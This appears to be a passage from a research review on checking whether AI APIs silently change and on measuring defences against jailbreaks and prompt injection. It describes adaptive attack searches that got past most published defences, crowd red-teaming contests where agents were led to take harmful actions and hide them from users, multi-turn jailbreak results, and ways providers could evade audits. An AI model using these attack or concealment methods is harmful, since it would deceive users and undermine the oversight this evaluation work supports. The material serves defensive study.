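The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or quantised (stored with fewer digits per weight to save money). Its power was much lower when the only difference was the use of 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. This is consistent with its low AUC in the later comparison, where many of the changes were very small.

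In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta had published, and failed it only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than $1. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as the outputs of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that alter outputs. Percy Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the study, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team disclosed this and stated that no provider saw the results before publication. The results do not show how these companies serve models today.

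For a closed model, the reference has to be the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check resellers, which have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model. The test asks five simple questions, such as picking a number or a colour from a list, 50 times each. Each model consistently favours certain answers, so the pattern of its choices can identify it. With 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test clearly separated substitutes from the real model. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced, after a one-off reference sample of 5,000 requests. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, reports catching all 155 substitutions it tested, with no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints.

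Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its settings. Their minor changes were neutral system prompts, shorter output limits and, for two open models only, a slight change in randomness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under each of the prompts and output limits, but some minor changes made GPT-6 Sol and the two open models fail often. With larger changes, such as an assigned persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit. A customer checking for a swapped model would consider these failures false alarms. A defence researcher might want to be alerted, because the system prompt is part of the system under test, but the test can't identify which component changed.

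Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to avoid such false alarms by allowing for the many legitimate ways to serve the same model. Their test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints they checked. It can detect a service that sends 10% of requests to another model, but the tester has to score the answers on their own hardware.

### A test that needs only output tokens

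In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost of testing without log-probabilities by looking for "border inputs". These are prompts for which at least two candidates for the model's first output token have equal, or nearly equal, top scores.

The temperature formula shows why prompts with two tied candidate tokens are sensitive to small changes. If the tokens' scores differ by d, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). At an exact tie, d is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%. If the gap had started at 1 and grown to 1.05, the first token would have appeared practically every time at this lower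 temperature, both before and after the update, so the tester would not have detected the change.

Rounding and server noise produce many exact ties in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the tester sends one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps the prompts that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

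They then sampled each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference, and three times at each later check. Three samples of one input would be too few, because an unchanged model with an exact tie between two tokens gives the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. Averaging over five inputs reduces the effect of such coincidences.

On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for a full check every hour. Model equality testing at temperature 0 cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They found eight changes, counting only those where the new pattern lasted at least four days. A public change log directly confirms one of the eight, which is better evidence than the earlier field study had.

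| Method | What the tester needs | Reported cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log-probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Changes that appear only after the first token, such as shorter answers |
| Model equality testing | Output text and a reference sample | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | Very small changes to the weights |
| Border inputs | A visible first token and prompts that produce ties | $2.20 a year for a full check every hour | Changes after the first token, and any change on a service that hides its reasoning and can't turn it off |
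| Fixed-choice questions | Output text and a trusted reference service | $0.003–$0.048 per audit | Changes on a service that recognises the questions |

### Why an alarm reveals little about a defence

All these methods use harmless prompts, which seriously limits their value for defence research. The experiments with log-probabilities, border inputs and fixed-choice questions changed weights, prompts or settings, but not a safety filter, so what follows about filters is inferred rather than measured.

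A monitor that sends only the letter "x" can miss changes to a defence that matter to an attacker. For example, a filter might score each prompt for danger and block anything above 0.8. If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.6 without announcing it, an attack that scores 0.7 will no longer reach the model. But if "x" scores 0.01, it will still pass the filter, and the model will respond to it as before. The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 would have been similarly hard to find, because few requests triggered it.

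A tester could add prompts that are closer to what the filter blocks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* did something similar with more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, and detected changes in moderation over time. It also found that refusals are becoming harder to recognise, because some models now give a limited "safe completion" instead of openly refusing. However, sensitive encyclopedia pages are very different from jailbreaks, and prompts that resemble real attacks could move the tester's account into a stricter setting.

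Even when a test detects a change with a p-value of 0.001, it does not show whether the system became easier to attack, harder to attack or neither. The statistic S adds up absolute differences, so swapping the two dates does not change its value. The statistic by Gao and colleagues is symmetrical in the same way.

The size of the statistic is also a poor guide to how much the system's resistance to attack has changed. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392) between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on a programming test, and they did not compare the measure with differences in attack success. A change of server hardware might shift many probabilities without affecting any attack, while a little extra training on refusals might stop a whole class of attacks but shift few probabilities. A tester has to attack the system again to learn whether it has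 become easier or harder to attack.

When a provider introduces an update gradually, a test that raises no alarm is also weak evidence that the system is unchanged. If a share π of requests goes to the new version, the tester sees the mixture (1 − π)P + πQ of the old and new output distributions, which is harder to distinguish from P when π is small. In simulations by Miao and colleagues with an even mixture, estimates of π had a typical error of about six percentage points with 250 requests and about three with 1,000.

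A provider that wanted to conceal a change could recognise the test prompts and answer them as before. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recommends publishing some test prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second, rotating set private. If only the private set shows a change, the provider may have adapted to the public one.

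### Snapshots and version labels

Providers know what they have changed, so they could give testers better information than any outside test. Most commonly, they offer dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which customers can request by name instead of the general "gpt-4o". Providers present snapshots as fixed, and researchers widely treat them that way. Ristea and Mavroudis object that the system prompt, filters and server software can still change while the name stays the same, and that customers cannot verify that they haven't.

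OpenAI offers a more detailed label, system_fingerprint, a code sent with a response and meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account each time, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. The four dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a snapshot's responses. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't include it.

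A new code does not prove that the model's behaviour changed, since OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers. Log-probability tracking had found no changes on OpenAI's endpoints the year before. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many of the codes reflect differences between servers that have little effect on the answers. A code that changes constantly is of little use to a benchmark that needs to detect changes in behaviour.

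A model name without a date is even less reliable evidence that the system is unchanged. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o too agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so anyone who had tested it the week before could not tell from the name whether their results still applied.

### Change logs and retirement

A good change log can confirm a change that a statistical test only suggests. The one log that confirmed a detected change was Together AI's, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Lambda and Nebius would not give details even when researchers asked about particular changes. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" of an AI system. A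 new filter threshold might not count as substantial.

A change log can list only the changes the provider knows about. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Companies eventually withdraw snapshots, and then nobody outside the company can repeat a test on them. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish models by features of their writing, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. Four of the five OpenAI models they used were no longer available by January 2024. Researchers who see a retirement notice at least know how long they have left to run tests. A redirect like Together AI's is riskier for anyone who misses the notice, because the old name keeps working, and a researcher who reran an old benchmark under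 that name would get a full set of results for the wrong model.

### Proof of which model answered

Hardware attestation could let customers check whether a system has changed instead of taking the provider's word for it. The provider runs the model inside a protected part of a chip and, when the system starts, commits to a particular set of weights and settings. The chip then signs every answer with a key tied to that commitment. Changing the committed weights or settings produces a different attestation report, so a customer can detect the change without seeing the weights. The customer still has to trust that the provider set up the hardware honestly.

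A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative that lets the provider prove that a model with a certain digital fingerprint produced an answer, without revealing anything else about the model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier. A 2024 system called zkLLM handles language models, but Chauvin and colleagues report that it takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a commercial chatbot. TOPLOC, from 2025, is much faster because it checks a compact summary of the model's calculations.

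In May 2026, testers could not routinely use zero-knowledge proofs or hardware attestation. Ristea and Mavroudis described zero-knowledge proofs as a subject of active research, and said that the key management needed for hardware attestation at commercial scale did not yet exist for AI systems. Both techniques also need the provider's cooperation, unlike the statistical tests.

How useful either proof would be for defence research depends on what the provider commits to. A proof that covers only the model's weights would still be valid after the filter threshold in the earlier example moved from 0.8 to 0.6. Ristea and Mavroudis count filters and system prompts as part of a system's configuration. If a provider included these in the commitment, a researcher could verify that two wrappers had faced the same hidden filter without learning how the filter works.

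## The attacks used in the test

A comparison of two wrappers behind the same hidden filter is still unfair if one of them faces weaker attacks. Testers take attacks from fixed lists, from programs that search for a way past a particular defence, or from people who try to break it by hand.

| Source of attacks | Main cost | What the attacker needs to know | Problem with hidden parts | Problem with updates |
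|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static set | About one query per attack, once the list exists | Nothing about this system | A filter may stop most of the list before it reaches the model | Developers fix known attacks, so the list gets weaker |
| Automated search | Tens to thousands of queries per goal, and often a second model to write the attacks | How close each attempt came | Identical refusals give the program nothing to learn from | Results from before the update misdirect later attempts |
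| People | Prizes or wages, and days or weeks of work | The goal and the visible response | They spend attempts guessing what stopped them | Early and late participants attack different systems |

### Static attack sets

A static attack set is a fixed list of attack prompts that testers run unchanged on every system. Anyone with the list can easily repeat the test. A static set also helps testers track one system over time, because a change in the score can't come from a change in the attacks.

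A low success rate for ready-made attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used the ready-made attack that comes with AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks for software agents. The attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so its 0% success rate against each of the seven defences they added could not show whether any of them helped. An automated search for attacks then succeeded against the undefended model on 75% of the tasks.

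The result also depends on which model the attacks first worked on. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took 2,679 successful prompt injections from a public competition and replayed them on a range of models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Almost none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who used only the Qwen attacks would conclude that almost nothing works on Claude.

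To limit misuse, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen but not against any closed model. The public sample is therefore of little use for testing closed models.

A static set also tends to favour models that came out after it. In the replay, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be harder to attack, but the list included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weakness.

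### Automated search

A program that adapts its attacks to a defence works in a loop:

1. Propose several candidate attacks.
2. Send them to the defended system and score how close each one came.
3. Keep the most promising.
4. Use these to produce the next candidates, and start again.

Nasr and colleagues used three automated versions of this loop. One uses gradients, which requires white-box access, and they consider gradient methods still unreliable for language models. Such methods also need many queries. The best-known one uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512 queries each) to improve a string of 20 tokens. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours on chatbot websites, and at that rate the attack would take about seven months.

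In the reinforcement learning method, a second language model wrote the attacks and learned from their results. It had five attempts in each session and 32 sessions for each test case. Nasr and colleagues also gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence, which is a direct way to make an attack adaptive.

The third method resembles breeding. One model rewrites earlier attacks, another rates the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. Nasr and colleagues capped it at 800 queries per task, though most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Testing a single defence on their 80 AgentDojo tasks would take ten days at the chatbot rate even with 150 queries per task, and 53 days with the full 800. If the provider updated the system partway through, the early and late tasks would test different defences, and the program would keep building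 on attacks that had scored well against the old one.

Hidden parts hinder a search for successful attacks more than they hinder a static set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues explain that a search program that receives only a success or failure result for each attempt cannot recognise progress, so it can only guess at random. Their search had access to the target's full response and, for filters, the confidence score. A commercial service often returns the same short refusal for a near miss and a hopeless attempt. Some providers reveal more. Anthropic, for example, provides a field naming the classifier that fired, which helps a tester attribute a refusal but could help an attacker in the same way.

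### Twelve published defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used these methods and a group of human attackers to re-examine 12 published defences. Their paper appeared in October 2025. The defences fell into four groups:

- Three changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted material.
- Three trained the model on examples of attacks.
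- Four were filters that try to recognise an attack.
- Two relied on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden test question.

For each of the 12 defences, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The chosen attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but a search-based attack reached 96%. Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter, did little better than filters whose design is public.

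Results for MELON, one of the secret-based defences, give an estimate of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, a search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, while a search given full details of its design and code succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points in this case, but most attacks still succeeded.

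Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they used each original paper's benchmark where they could and did not run every attack on every defence. Their AgentDojo results show why this warning matters even where the tasks and the query limit were the same. The table gives the success rates of AgentDojo's static attack and of the search on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
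|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

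Spotlighting does worst of the seven defences against the search on Gemini and best on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard and MELON tie under the static attack on Gemini but are 18 points apart under the search. GPT-5 Mini appears easier to break with Protect AI's filter than with no defence, but the difference is only about five of the 80 tasks, and the filter's row leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible. Nasr and colleagues also report that results varied a lot between runs of the same search. They ran each search once, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance.

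Nasr and colleagues also left out an important kind of defence, in which the system fixes its plan of action before the model reads any outside material, so that a hidden instruction cannot add a step. The reason was that the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Several of the researchers had helped to design one such system, CaMeL. The team cautions that these systems suit a limited range of tasks and make an agent less useful. The 12 results are strong evidence against testing defences with old attacks, but they do not show that every possible defence fails.

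### Human attackers

The study's human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text, but nobody told them that some agents had a defence.

The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The human figure combines the efforts of up to several hundred people and the search had a single run, so the comparison does not show that a typical person beats the search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on about 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

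Success rates per attempt from the same contest are harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues ran each chosen task with and without the defence, as a careful comparison requires. But with the PromptGuard filter, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it also rose on four of the other five models. A filter that only blocks material should not make a model easier to attack. The people who attacked the filtered version were probably more skilled or more practised than those who attacked the unfiltered one.

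A benchmark can reduce this problem by randomly assigning people to the defended and undefended systems and giving each person the same number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues suggest equal attempts as a more reliable way to compare people with programs. They also recommend telling human testers which defences are present, since an attacker may find out anyway.

### Attack budgets

An attack budget includes the queries, money, time and human skill available to the attacker, as well as the feedback the system gives after each attempt. Two tests with the same number of queries can therefore have very different budgets. For example, an expert who sees the agent's reasoning can do more with a hundred attempts than a beginner who sees only refusals.

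A model's score at one query limit can mislead about its score at another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) replayed selected attacks from a large public competition and measured the share of harmful behaviours that each model showed at least once. The models ranged from about 20% to 60% with one query per behaviour, but most were close to 100% with ten, so the large differences between them had almost disappeared.

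When a defence suspends accounts, the result of a test can depend more on how many accounts the tester has than on how strong the filter is. Suppose defences A and B use the same filter, and a good search needs about 150 attempts to find a way past it. A allows unlimited attempts, while B suspends an account after 20 blocked attacks. A tester with five accounts gets 100 attempts at B and reports a success rate of 0%, compared with 100% for A. An attacker with eight accounts gets 160 attempts and breaks B too.

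Hidden feedback can have the same effect. If B allows unlimited attempts but gives the same reply to every failure, the search may need 1,500 attempts instead of 150. A tester who stops at 800 will again report 0%.

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of resources because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They leave open how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a cluster of GPUs has run for 24 hours is not secure in the way cryptography is, where an attack would need more computation than anyone has.

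That standard is right for a claim that a defence cannot be broken, but a delay can still be useful. B is better than A against the attacker described earlier, who has one paid account and a week to spare, because this person has to stop after 20 attempts. B's advantage shrinks if new accounts are free and grows if each one requires a verified identity. Delay also gives the provider time to respond. If it notices seven suspensions for similar attacks within a few hours, it may be able to fix the weakness before attempt 150.

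The benefit disappears if the attacker can practise somewhere else. They could develop the attack on an open model, or on another product that uses the same model but doesn't suspend accounts, and then need only one attempt on B. The benefit also disappears if one person finds an attack and shares it. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Anyone who obtained that template would have skipped most of the search.

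A tester can report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, how many accounts the test used, what they cost, and whether the provider suspended any. If the test ended because the accounts ran out, the tester can report "no success in 100 attempts", but not that attacks fail. To measure the filter separately from the suspensions, a tester needs accounts that the provider has agreed not to block.

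### Public competitions

Public competitions provide more human effort than most research groups could pay for. Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants. Dziemian and colleagues, who published the results in March 2026, counted 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios after removing duplicates, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is less than $5 in prize money per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the models and the time of participants who won nothing.

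In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task, such as sorting emails, reviewing code or filling in a web page. The participant controlled one piece of the material the agent would read next. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer to the user.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants broke Claude at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini in all 37. Gemini's 8.5% is the share of single attempts by a crowd of mixed ability that succeeded. It happens to match the two figures for GPT-6 Astra, but each of the three measures something different.

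#### What makes the models comparable

The organisers gave every model a false name that differed from one participant to the next, so participants could not target a company they disliked or avoid a model known to be difficult. The website listed the models alphabetically by false name and preselected the first, which made the default choice effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

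The shared period also matters because techniques for attacking models spread quickly, so a model tested in March faces different attacks from one tested in June. In the Arena, participants attacked nearly all the models during the same two main rounds. GPT-5.1 joined for the second round only, so its attack success rate covers fewer scenarios and reflects attacks by more experienced participants. OpenAI's o3 also joined the 2025 competition late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

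The systems were tested over the same period, but any of them could have changed during it. The models' ranking stayed largely stable during the Arena, so a large change is unlikely, but a small update to one model could have gone unnoticed because the crowd's effort varied.

#### What limits the comparison

Participants could switch between models and scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. Dividing successes by attempts corrects for the number of attempts but not for their quality. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and if they moved on from a difficult model after an hour, its remaining attempts came mostly from weaker attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the attack success rate against a model and its number of attackers. This is some evidence that differences in the number of attackers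 didn't distort the comparison, but it doesn't rule out an effect from differences in their skill.

The test also differed from normal use in how models reasoned. Many current models can work through a problem before they answer, but the organisers switched this off for ten of the 13 models so that those without the ability would not be at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it. Evidence on how much reasoning matters is mixed. In the replay of selected attacks, Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. In the 2025 competition, reasoning had a marginal benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and longer reasoning had a negligible one for o3-mini. No standard correction converts an Arena score into a score for the model in normal use.

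The organisers also asked developers to turn off filters that some of them run by default, so the results compare the models without the filters customers would normally have. Many of the tools were simulated by a language model that made up their responses. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions. The attack success rate was 2.5% in these scenarios and 4.8% in those with simulated tools. The researchers suspect that the greater realism of the coding scenarios explains part of the difference, perhaps because the models had seen similar material in safety training.

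Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much. But even with these advantages, the average attempt was not a strong attack. When attacks that had already worked somewhere were replayed, success rates reached 53% on Qwen3 VL, far above any rate in the live contest. The organisers also ran each attack only once, and many that succeeded failed when retried on the same model.

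Gray Swan ran the contest and led the study, but Anthropic had proposed it, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among its authors. All three companies had models in the test, and Anthropic's did best. The false names protect against bias among participants, but not in the choice of scenarios or settings. The British institute and its American counterpart have the full data and could check the results.

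#### The 2025 competition and later rounds

Gray Swan's earlier competition, in March and April 2025, was larger. Its figures use a different denominator, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, although the earlier ones look much worse for the models.

| | 2025 agent competition | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models and scenarios | 22 and 44 | 13 and 41 |
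| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| What counts as a success | A violation of the agent's rules | A harmful action, in most scenarios one that the agent's answer also conceals |
| Denominator of the success rate | User sessions with each model | Attempts on each model |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7%, and 27.1% for prompt injections hidden in outside material. But 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. The rates most likely differ because one session could contain several attempts. The Arena's overall rate is 3.2% of attempts, but it would be 12.8% if the denominator included only the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging. The apparent fall from 27.1% in 2025 to single figures in the Arena therefore does not measure progress.

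The contests have continued with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The test of Astra used attacks from the 2026 competitions. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week contest against agents in the software that customers actually use, which would remove one of the Arena's main limits.

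*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) also tested some newer models in different agent software. In one set of tasks that included legal work, hidden instructions succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent software, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's, and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's. In another program, OpenClaw, the rate for Claude was 12.5%. These rates are far above the Arena's, but the two tests used different tasks and attacks, so the rates do not show that the newer models are weaker.

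One result from the same tests shows that a low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model is well defended. Attacks succeeded only 30.9% of the time against an open model with 120 billion parameters, less often than against the GPT models, even though the open model's safety training was weaker. It could hold less text at once and often missed the hidden instruction. Missing the instruction lowers the score just as filtering it out would, but the model would have no such protection with a shorter document.

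### Single prompts and conversations

Most static sets, including HarmBench and the large one from the industry group MLCommons, consist of single prompts, each judged on one reply. Real attackers can answer a refusal, rephrase the request, or build up to it over several messages. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They work at Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems.

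Results reported in May 2026 cover 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn part used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows eight of the models, ordered by single-turn result.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
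|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite looks much weaker than GPT-5.4 in the first column but much stronger in the second, with the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. A company that chose a model by its single-turn score could therefore pick one that does badly in conversations. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, and Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model with such a gap.

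However, the number of turns cannot be the whole explanation. An attacker allowed several messages can always stop after the first, so with the same prompts and goals, extra turns should not reduce the chance of success. The much lower multi-turn rates for the Nova models suggest that the two parts of the test used attacks of different kinds or difficulty. Conley and Chang also count multi-turn success per attack. Each conversation contains 4.8 attacks on average, so counting per conversation could give much higher rates.

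The type of conversation made less difference on average than the choice of model. Success rates across all 15 models ranged from about 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, but within each type the gap between the best and worst models was about 80 to 90 percentage points. Results for particular topics are much less reliable, because most combinations of model and topic had only five attacks.

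With reasoning on, the multi-turn success rate against Grok fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, a far larger effect than the earlier competition had found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3-mini. Disabling reasoning, as the Arena did, may therefore penalise some models much more than others.

Conley and Chang describe their results as the behaviour of the models alone, without a product's system prompt or content filters. An outside tester can't always be sure of that, because some developers run filters behind their APIs by default, and the Arena's organisers had to ask them to switch these off. A low score in the table might partly reflect such a filter.

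Cisco concludes in its summary of the study that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as filters and monitoring, and mentions its own product, Cisco AI Defense. The high multi-turn rates are a reason to look for additional protection, but the study did not test any of these measures, so it provides no evidence that they would stop the same attackers. Nasr and colleagues did test filters, and their search got past most of them.

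## Scoring attacks and the cost of a defence

Two teams could send identical attacks to the same system and publish different success rates if they combined the attempts differently or used different judges. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it is fair to compare two such rates. They base their answer on measurement theory from the social sciences, which deals with quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

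### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate resembles an opinion poll. A poll of 1,000 voters matters because of what it suggests about everyone else, and a test on 100 goals matters because of what it suggests about attacks that nobody has tried. Chouldechova and colleagues write α for the underlying quantity, and four choices determine it:

- the goals, meaning the population of harmful requests from which the tester draws
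- the success criterion, a rule s that gives 1 if an answer is really harmful and 0 if it is not
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources and the system's settings
- the way the tester combines several attempts into one result for each goal.

With a single attempt at each goal,

α = P(s(L(P); P) = 1),

where P is a request drawn at random from the population and L(P) is the system's answer to it.

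Small differences in test conditions can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on the open model Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. An outside tester cannot see most of these settings on a closed system.

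Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each test accurately measures what it is supposed to.

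Badly chosen prompts make a measurement of attack success invalid. In an earlier comparison of 17 attacks, Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the prompts concerned political activities, and the attacks had success rates above 80% on these with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. The high success rates therefore show mainly that the models answered questions they were allowed to answer.

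### Repeated attempts

Suppose a tester tries three attacks on each of four goals. The first attack works on two goals, the second works on a third goal, and the last never works. Three of the 12 attempts succeed, so the success rate per attempt is 25%. The best single attack succeeds on 50% of the goals, and at least one attack succeeds on 75% of them. Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as "the" attack success rate. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists an average over attempts, success in any of N attempts, and success with any of several variants of an attack. The figure for the best single attack is also too high if the tester picks that attack using the same goals on which it is scored.

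If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 14% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. For each goal, the first attack collected eight answers under each of 49 settings of the model, and a program picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. The second attack, which used gradients, got one answer per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates estimate different quantities, so they cannot show which attack is more effective.

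The formula applies to each goal separately, and an average over goals can hide how much repeated attempts help an attacker. A chatbot that always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80 scores 20% whether each request is tried once or 50 times. A chatbot that complies with each of the 100 one time in five also scores about 20% with one attempt per request, but nearly 100% with 50. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models. When they made the models' choice of words more random, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 attempts kept rising.

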